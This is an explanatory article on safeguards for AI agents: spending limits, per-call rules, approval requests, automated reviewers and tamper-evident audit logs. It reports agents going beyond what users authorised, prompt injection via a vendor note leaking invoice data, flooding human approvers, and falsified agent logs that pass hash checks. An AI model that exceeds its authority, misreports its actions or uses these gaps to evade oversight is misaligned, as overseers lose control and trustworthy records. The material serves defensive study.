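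Spending limits can also stop a payment before it goes out. A limit on each payment doesn't prevent fifty refunds just below it, so a useful limit also counts what the agent has already spent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that has used 60 units of a 100-unit budget. A further payment of 70 fails the check, but one of 40 passes. Trading firms check automated orders against similar limits before sending them. A limit caps the loss but doesn't establish that the payment is right, so an agent with a €500 limit can still send €400 to the wrong supplier.

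Tight permissions also block useful work. LeanGuard is a program that checks each of an agent's calls before it reaches the tool. Sankar and colleagues tried it on DTap, a test in which attackers try to misuse agents, and let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks through direct instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the exception because its ordinary tasks rarely required changes. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

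The drawbacks therefore depend on how closely the permissions fit the job. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that creates a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the policy from the request and the tool documentation. Separate software then checks every tool call against it. The agent doesn't keep permissions from earlier tasks, but the quality of the policy depends on how well the model interprets a request such as "handle my travel".

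Programmers often run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated area it cannot reach out of. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 84%. The protection depends on the sandbox being configured correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that each new capability needs more configuration and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

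### Fixed rules on each call

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use, and rules can determine whether a particular use is acceptable in the circumstances. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks in tau2-bench, where the cancellation tool accepts any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy prohibits. They added four short programs to check requests before they reached the tools. Before a cancellation, for example, one program checked the database for the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip.

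With these rules, the small model gpt-4o-mini completed 42.0% of the tasks, compared with 29.6% without them, and a repeat with new random seeds produced almost the same gain. The newer gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test. Blocking a prohibited change improved the success rate because the agent could then look for a permitted solution, though it did not always find one. In one task, the same rule repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

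The cancellation rule blocked 161 requests, none of which appeared in the benchmark's correct solutions. It also worked when a customer lied about a booking to get a prohibited cancellation. Agents with the rules handled that task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one run in 16. The baggage rule blocked 42 requests, but 40 of them were changes that the correct solution required. Both rules ran with perfect consistency, but as *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns, a deterministic rule can still be wrong or lack a necessary exception.

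Some rules depend on what happened earlier. An agent may have to look up a booking before cancelling it, or may be allowed to change an order only once. LeanGuard keeps a history of the agent's actions so it can check these rules. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's verdicts always follow from them. Agents in tau2-bench carried out at least 33 prohibited calls without LeanGuard and none with it. Telling the agent which rule it had broken kept overall task success at about the same level. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's policy. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, and the proof wouldn't detect an omission made at that stage.

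Designers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed so that a faulty check would not hold up legitimate work, while LeanGuard blocks the action. Blocking is safer for a payment that nobody can recover.

Harm that builds up over several permitted calls is harder to catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

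Software can catch this only if it has a record of where the file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others, and compares that history with the user's restriction. When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out prohibited actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary runs. The monitor blocks any action it lacks the evidence to assess, so gaps in its records can lead it to block permitted actions. The share of ordinary runs completed fell from 83.3% with full records to 76.7% with partial ones.

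A permitted but mistaken action passes all of these checks. Suppose a customer has two refundable bookings and asks the agent to cancel Tuesday's, but the agent cancels Thursday's. The cancellation goes through because the customer owns both bookings, the fare allows either to be cancelled, and the agent looked up the record first.

### Trial runs on a copy

In a trial run, the agent works on a copy of the files or database, and a person or program checks what changed. This is most useful when the effects of a request are hard to predict from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can execute any code in that file. A trial run could list the files the script altered or deleted.

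Developers can try out rules in the same way. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules and replays each rule on recorded agent runs before anyone relies on it. One draft rule would have refused 95.9% of the payment requests in telecom runs that had ended successfully. A similar replay would probably have exposed the faulty baggage rule too.

The copy has to be separated from the original, and PocketOS's practice copy was not. A copy also leaves out the people who will receive a message or payment, and the live system may change between the trial and the real action. In the booking example, the trial cancellation would run without an error, so somebody would still have to notice that it was for Thursday.

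### Delay and undo

A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. If a company holds its agent's payments until the next morning, a clerk can cancel one overnight before any money moves. An undo lets the change take effect but keeps what is needed to reverse it. Claude Code relies on undo for edits inside a project folder. These edits go through without a safety check because programmers can review them later in version control, a system that stores earlier versions of files.

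Either approach can catch mistakes that no rule anticipated, including the wrong cancellation, if somebody notices in time, but neither helps much with effects on outsiders that have already happened. Railway's 48-hour recovery window would have saved PocketOS's data, but people would still have been waiting at the rental counters until someone restored it.

### What an approval request has to show

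The customer in the booking example knew which booking to cancel, so they could have stopped the mistake. A person can stop a mistake only if the request contains enough information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Prohibited actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
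|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, seemed to help further, but with only 20 people in each group, that extra gain could easily be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 prohibited actions with each of the two most detailed requests. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the prohibited actions, in a study where they had nothing else to do.

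*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that the surrounding software put its own warning above the agent's description of a command, because a model can give a calm explanation for a dangerous one.

### Does the decision control the action?

An approval system must ensure that work a person rejects stops and work a person approves is completed. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, since an agent could respect every rejection by doing nothing, or complete every approved task by doing everything.

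Researchers wrote 100 cases using the retail tools from τ-bench. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and scored the runs with state checks. The three models completed 293 of 300 approved cases (96 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5). None of them carried out the rejected action in any of the 300 rejected runs.

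Each model completed 100 trials without a failure, so by the rule of three its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The paper's interval, which uses a slightly different formula, has an upper limit of 3.7%. The results can't be combined into 300 independent trials, because all three models faced the same 100 cases.

The seven unfinished cases varied in seriousness. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one of two orders and then asked again about the other, which the customer had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on an order. A third seems defensible, because the agent had found a price difference on an exchange and asked the customer to confirm it. In 3,300 further runs with approvals only, the models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%. When the agent also received a running list of approved and completed work, all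 450 runs succeeded, but the gains over the ordinary instructions were small enough to be chance.

The bigger failures were in the software around the models. Deng and colleagues found these failures by keeping the agents' requests and the human decisions fixed and observing how the software handled them.

CrewAI, a framework for building agents, dropped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals, but in some workflows with parallel or branching steps it didn't put the approved step back in the queue when work resumed. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked, so testing only rejections would not have revealed the fault. After the researchers repaired the scheduling, all 672 approved actions went through. The runs repeated 42 tasks in different configurations, so the 50% failure rate is weak evidence of how often CrewAI would drop approved actions in ordinary use.

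When a person approved two cancellations in a single reply, Google's Agent Development Kit lost one approval and carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with each model. Both cancellations went through when the person answered the requests separately. The software has to link each approval to its own action, because a general record that the person said yes doesn't show what remains to be done.

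Agno, another framework, acted on an approval whose condition was no longer met. In a simulated bank, a person approved a transfer provided that a minimum reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment went through first and left too little to cover both the transfer and the reserve. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four tests with each model. In related tests, the person sent a message withdrawing one transfer and approving a different one, and Agno sent the withdrawn transfer before it processed the message.

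An approval can be right when someone gives it but wrong by the time the software acts on it. LeanGuard's design addresses this by tying each confirmation to one exact action and one version of the relevant data, and accepting it only once. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* adds that when a person stops an agent, the software should withdraw every open approval request so that a late approval has no effect.

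Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps into automatic sequences. They attempted 100 and could make a fair comparison in 59. In 55 of these, pressing Reject stopped the action. In the other four, the action went ahead, even though an auditor looking only for an approval step would have found one in each. Three of the four never checked whether the reviewer had approved or rejected the action. One of these sent a customer a reply, another queued a video, and the third published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" in the status field.

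The researchers chose the retail cases for their risk of failure and the workflows because they had approval steps the researchers could interpret. Neither set is a sample of live use, so these results show how approval can fail, but not how often.

### How people treat approval requests

Even if software obeys every decision, people still have to decide well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% the company published earlier. If 97% of requests are harmless, a careful person would approve about that many, so the figure does not prove carelessness.

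The same announcement describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a product change, so an independent replication would be valuable.

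People outside the software industry do better, at least over a short session. Yan asked 34 of them to approve or reject each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved 40% of those. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and 30 of the 34 approved it. The approval rate for the other six was 32%.

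Another group of 35 people could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, a higher rate than the group that had set no rules. The comparison is imperfect because a rule of "never" blocked actions without asking, so the two groups saw different sets of requests. But 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group had a person's explicit approval.

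Programmers describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 of them about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people tend to describe their own habits generously. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

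Some people stop answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about how agents handle files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the software was set to approve everything.

It is harder to tell whether people approve an agent's work out of habit or because they have learned that the agent deserves trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The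 researchers think habit is the more likely explanation, but they did not measure the code's quality directly, and the agents may have improved. The Anthropic experiment avoids this problem because the planted command was dangerous regardless of how well the agent had performed before.

### Is approval only nominal control?

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues from the 93% figure that human approval is not working as a meaningful control. The experiments strengthen that case. If people approve most dangerous requests, the approval step does little to prevent harm but still records that a person agreed. Attackers can also exploit this by flooding the approver with requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding a simulated approver always succeeded when the number of requests was unlimited, and succeeded about half the time when it was limited.

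Anthropic has a second model review most actions. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

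The reviewer did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. An earlier version of it missed 17% of them, usually because it recognised the danger but mistook an instruction for consent. A request to "clean up" some proposed code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of five commercial agents, argues that users often have to choose between a stream of permission requests and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

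Defenders of human approval reply that it can work if software asks for it only before rare, consequential actions and shows the exact details. Shi and DiFranzo argue something similar, and would add checkpoints where uncertainty is high or an action affects other people. People's behavior gives this argument some support. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the automated reviewer handle all his coding, but checks each comment himself when Claude reviews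 another team's work.

Making approval requests rarer is unlikely to be enough on its own. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, and some of the rejected plans were probably just plans the user didn't like. Using a model that assumes people tire of requests, *Approve What, Exactly?* also found that asking less often helps only if the remaining requests are the important ones. None of these experiments tested what defenders of human approval propose, which is that a qualified person with time to think sees a few serious requests and bears some of the consequences. A physician signing off a prescription is closer to that arrangement than a programmer approving one command after another.

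Keeping a person involved is most justified where software cannot settle the question. A rule can establish that a fare is refundable, so asking a person to confirm it wastes their attention, but only the customer knows whether the booking should be for Tuesday or Thursday. Hossain and colleagues suggest that their monitor could similarly send a person the cases it can't assess, along with a list of the missing evidence. Because of the failures Deng and colleagues found, someone also has to check the database afterwards to see whether the software did what the person decided.

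## What record must an action leave for an outsider to check it?

A company that runs an agent can check its own database to see whether a refund went through. A customer who disputes the refund usually can't, and neither can an auditor or a court until the company hands over its records. These outsiders depend on the audit trail, the records they can use to reconstruct what the agent did, who authorized it and what effect it had.

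*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, and then drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email disclosed private information. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues argue that an outsider can reach a defensible verdict only if the records meet five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

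The record must contain enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the action. A log might record that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or what came back. Even if that log included every query, an investigator couldn't tell whether the agent had read one customer's address or ten thousand. The researchers therefore separately measure how many relevant actions appear in the record and how much of the necessary detail it keeps about each.

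The record also has to cover the context. Suppose the log contains the database query and the email, but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email and that a person approved a reworded one. An investigator couldn't tell whether the email was a routine message or a way around the check. According to Nian and colleagues, retries, approvals and handovers between agents are among the things current tools record least well.

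The record must contain the facts needed to decide whether an action complied with a rule. A company might forbid its agent to contact an outside service after reading customer data unless software has first removed the names. If the log doesn't show what kind of data the agent read, nobody can tell whether the rule applied.

The record has to let an outsider trace responsibility for the action. In one example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. If the log shows only a call by B, an investigator will see B as the source of the problem and miss both A, which started the task, and the add-on, which made the call.

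Finally, the outsider needs a reason to trust the record. A detailed log in an ordinary database table is weak evidence if the company can edit it without leaving a trace. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that accepts only new entries, a log with a hash chain, and a log with digital signatures.

### Why one missing field matters so much

Suppose a shop requires a person to approve every refund before its AI agent pays it. To check this rule, an auditor needs to know who approved each refund and when. If the shop's log doesn't record approvals, the auditor can't check whether any refund followed the rule, even if the log has the exact amount, time and account number for each one.

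The verdict is then "undecidable", meaning that the records needed to confirm or refute the claim are missing. In the formal version by Nian and colleagues, a rule is decidable only if every field it requires survives in the record of at least one relevant step. The log's format determines which fields exist, so a missing field affects every action and every rule that uses the field. The shop also couldn't check whether a manager had approved the large refunds, or whether anyone had approved their own.

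The paper says this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of "decidable". That definition is slightly too strict. If a rule requires both an approval and an amount below €100, a refund of €500 breaks it whether or not anyone approved, so an auditor can detect the violation even if the record omits the approval. But an auditor can never confirm that an action complied with a rule if the record lacks a field the rule depends on.

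Nobody can restore a field that the software never recorded, although some of the information may survive elsewhere. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent produces. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent without logs. This could help establish which agent wrote the disputed email, but not whether anyone approved it.

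### How far current agents fall short

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to show that the problem is widespread. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. These are security weaknesses rather than gaps in audit trails. They reason that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect. The count may also include false alarms, since a later version of the same scanner reported 680 findings in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and then classed 615 of them as probable false alarms.

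*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The model quoted the lines behind each verdict and found no such record in any framework. Three kept a log that accepts only new entries, but the agent's own software wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log. A model from another company repeated the exercise and also found no record that met the standard.

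Checking and recording each action adds little delay, so speed does not explain the gap. Aegis, a program built by some of the *Auditable Agents* researchers, intercepts each tool call, checks it against the company's rules before it runs, and creates a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A task with a hundred calls would therefore take about a second longer in total, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds for each response.

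Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). By the rule of three, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. Aegis records which agent made a call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, so it only partly meets the condition on responsibility. All of this evidence comes from the authors' own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

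### What hash chains and signatures prove

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find another text with the same one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries in a log. Suppose an agent logs refunds of €40, €686 and €25. With H as the hash function and "+" meaning that two texts are joined end to end, the log stores three hashes:

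h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

If someone later changes €686 to €86, the second entry no longer produces h₂. Replacing h₂ with the new value doesn't hide the change, because h₃ depends on h₂ and would no longer match. An auditor can repeat the calculation and find the first entry whose hash doesn't match.

But anyone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this, someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint. If the auditor received h₃ on Monday, the company cannot pass off a rewritten version of those three entries on Friday, because its last hash would not match h₃.

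A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. The log's writer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The writer signs the latest hash with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Someone without the private key can't alter the log and produce a valid new signature, but the writer can, so a signed log needs an outside checkpoint too.

Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating much of it. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 rounds of pairing, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Proving that an entry is in the log therefore takes 14 32-byte hashes, or 448 bytes, and the outsider doesn't have to see any other entry. Zhang's system does not protect against someone with full control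 of the computer, who could stop the logging program and rebuild the tree.

### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes and signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, but they cannot establish its completeness, meaning that every relevant action was recorded. If an agent made four refunds and logged only the first three, the hashes of those three entries would be the same as if the fourth refund had never happened.

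Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs the records left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 they included a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified program, the record lacked calls that the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, so the list of completed actions could still be right. But an investigator could not tell from the record whether the agent had first tried something forbidden in a rejected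 call.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether each record was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The AI models correctly identified the software fault that the agent had worked on 74% to 91% of the time. A record can therefore help readers find out what went wrong even if they can't tell whether it is true.

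A second record, kept outside the control of the agent's software, worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged every message between that software and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed, then compared this record with the agent's own log. An item found only in the outside record had been omitted from the agent's log, and an item found only in the agent's log had been invented or changed later. The comparison exposed all 28 false aider records. In a later test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, it caught 64 of 66 altered records, and the check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

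An earlier test showed how much those rules matter. The comparison caught 109 of 115 altered records but also flagged 37 of 115 untouched ones, often because a tool's final output never goes back to the model and so never reaches the outside log. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the comparison flagged only one untouched record. All the tests used coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. A business system with many more routes to the outside world would probably need more exceptions.

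The second record should cover effects as well as messages. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the message log also contained the false result. The process log still held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded, and this revealed the false results in all 11 runs where a failure had occurred.

If the company is under suspicion, a second log that it controls is not enough either. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside log. A company could not easily alter those copies, though they cover only what passed between its software and the model.

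### A claim about every external email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies these ideas to an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The claim is too vague to check because it doesn't specify a period, policy or records. Zhao restates it to say that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant for each email before the agent sends it. The grant must name the recipient and contain the attachment's hash.

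The restated claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The firm could therefore pass the check while its agent sent unapproved emails without attachments, so readers of the verdict need to see the restated claim beside it.

The evidence is in three records: the log the agent writes itself, a permission server's record of grants, and a mail gateway's record of what left the firm. The table compares these three records for four emails.

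| Email | Agent's log | Permission server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Lists grant g-5531 | A user approved that grant three seconds before the agent's entry, for the same recipient and attachment | Delivery to that recipient, with a matching attachment hash | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | Shows a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no grant | Complete for the period, with no grant for this email | Delivery to an outside press address, with a matching attachment hash | Broke the policy |
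| tx-31 | Shows no grant, and lacks the identifier that links the records | Lost for that hour during a move to new storage | Not described | Undecidable |
| An unlogged email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account, which a person may also have used | Undecidable |

Email tx-19 supports the claim, but it is only one email. To support the whole claim, the auditor would have to match every relevant delivery in March to a valid grant and have evidence that the gateway log was complete.

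Email tx-23 alone is enough to contradict the claim, because it broke P-7, which requires a grant from the permission server. The user may well have clicked "yes" in the chat window and wanted the email sent, but the agent's own interface recorded that click, so it doesn't count as a grant.

Zhao argues against counting tx-31 as another violation just because no grant for it survives, since the server may have recorded one before its log was lost. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure. This is fair to an honest firm, but it could benefit a dishonest one, which would rather leave it unclear whether an email was a violation than have the violation proven. A rule that penalises missing records would remove much of that advantage.

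A valid signature does not prove that a log is complete. The agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails and the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor could tell which happened if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

### What agents add to an ordinary audit

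Auditors already compare a company's books with outside evidence such as bank confirmations. Zhao argues that agents make three further conditions necessary.

One requirement is a record that covers every relevant action and that the agent doesn't write. Suppose an agent claims that every email it sent in March was approved. In one version of March, it sends and logs two approved emails. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The claim is true in the first version and false in the second, but the agent's log is the same in both. Any method that relies only on this log must therefore give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

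Zhao also requires each grant to cover the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. Otherwise the agent could use approval for one document to send another. Signed payment instructions similarly tie an approval to its details. A record that says only "approved" is even weaker evidence. The n8n workflow, for example, wrote "Approved" after a rejection.

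The remaining condition is that auditors test whether the log is complete separately from whether it has been altered. Signing the agent's log doesn't change the proof's result, because the signatures would also be identical in both versions of March.

Zhao's proofs generously assume that the gateway and the permission server record events accurately, and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. The false records that Dai and colleagues created included invented actions as well as omissions. In Zhao's example, the gateway and the permission server belong to the firm, so they are independent of the team that runs the agent but not of the firm's management. An outsider who distrusts the whole firm would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the recipient's mail provider. Zhao made up all the records as teaching examples and has not tested the method on a working agent.

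### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, as Zhang notes. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

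Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended Article 113, the requirements apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

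Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that introduces a hiring agent in November 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to meet Article 12. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Many agents will be outside these rules. A coding agent or one that handles airline refunds isn't high-risk simply because it can delete data or move money. Zhao points out that Article 12, where it applies, requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could keep a log that meets this requirement and still be unable to show that a person approved its emails.

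The amended Act gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The Office can order a company to keep data and documents and to provide access to its systems, and can fine a company that supplies misleading information. These powers help with existing records, but they can't recover information about an event that the software never recorded.

### Draft standards for agent records

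Standards bodies are working on some of the missing detail, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant drafts. AI 300-1 provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work, so it has no set place to describe an approval step. AI 200-2, a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that benchmarks often measure proxies, which matters when a company cites a test score as evidence about its agent.

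The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a draft called AIMS on how agents identify themselves and obtain permissions. AIMS requires audit records that reveal tampering. Under AIMS, a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not enough to authorise an action. Zhao objects that the draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that an agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

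Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a broader design for tasks that pass through several organisations. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To find out which agent was at fault, the user's software, the agents and the airline would each keep records, linked by a shared identifier, of the user's instructions, the agents' actions, each handoff of a task and any changes in permission. The design keeps the audit service separate from the agent, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

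The table gives the status of these drafts in September 2026, along with two logging standards that Zhao lists.

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 300-1 | Documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Initial public draft, August 2026 |
| IETF AIMS | Agents' identities and permissions | First working-group draft, September 2026 |
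| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Audit records across organisations | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft stage |
| prEN 18229-1 | European standard on AI logging | Under approval |

None of the IETF and NIST drafts creates a legal duty. In the broader IETF proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on agent auditing. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, but work on the draft has continued. The proposed charter would have limited the working group to technical formats and left auditing policies to others. In reply to that proposal, Sweeney, an engineer who builds tools for delegating access, pointed out that many shopping sites have no permission server and recognise a customer only by a login cookie. Those sites would issue no grant for an auditor to check.

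### Privacy, storage and what an approver understood

Detailed records contain a lot of personal information. A log of an agent's work may hold a customer's messages, the documents the agent read and the services it contacted. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest storing hashes in shared logs and keeping the contents elsewhere under tighter control. An auditor could then confirm that an attachment was the approved one even though the log holds no copy. But if the company later deletes the file, the auditor can't tell from the hash what the company disclosed. The shared identifier that links records across organisations can also let those organisations follow the same person from one service to another, so the draft proposes encrypting it or using a different one for each service.

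Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim. This protects privacy but requires the company to know in advance which questions an outsider will ask. A field left out for privacy can make a later complaint impossible to settle, just like a field left out by mistake. Nian and colleagues acknowledge but do not resolve this conflict with data-protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more than they need.

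Storage seems to be a smaller problem, at least for text. Dai and colleagues found that the outside log had to be about 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. Theirs was 2.78 times the size because two of the agents rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. A company that runs agents all day would notice the storage cost, but it could limit the outside log to actions with serious effects.

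More fundamentally, records can't show what an approver understood. For tx-19, matching records from three systems show that someone using a particular account approved that attachment for that recipient, but not whether the person opened the file. The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues approved some prohibited actions even with the clearest request, and each of those approvals could have produced a valid grant.

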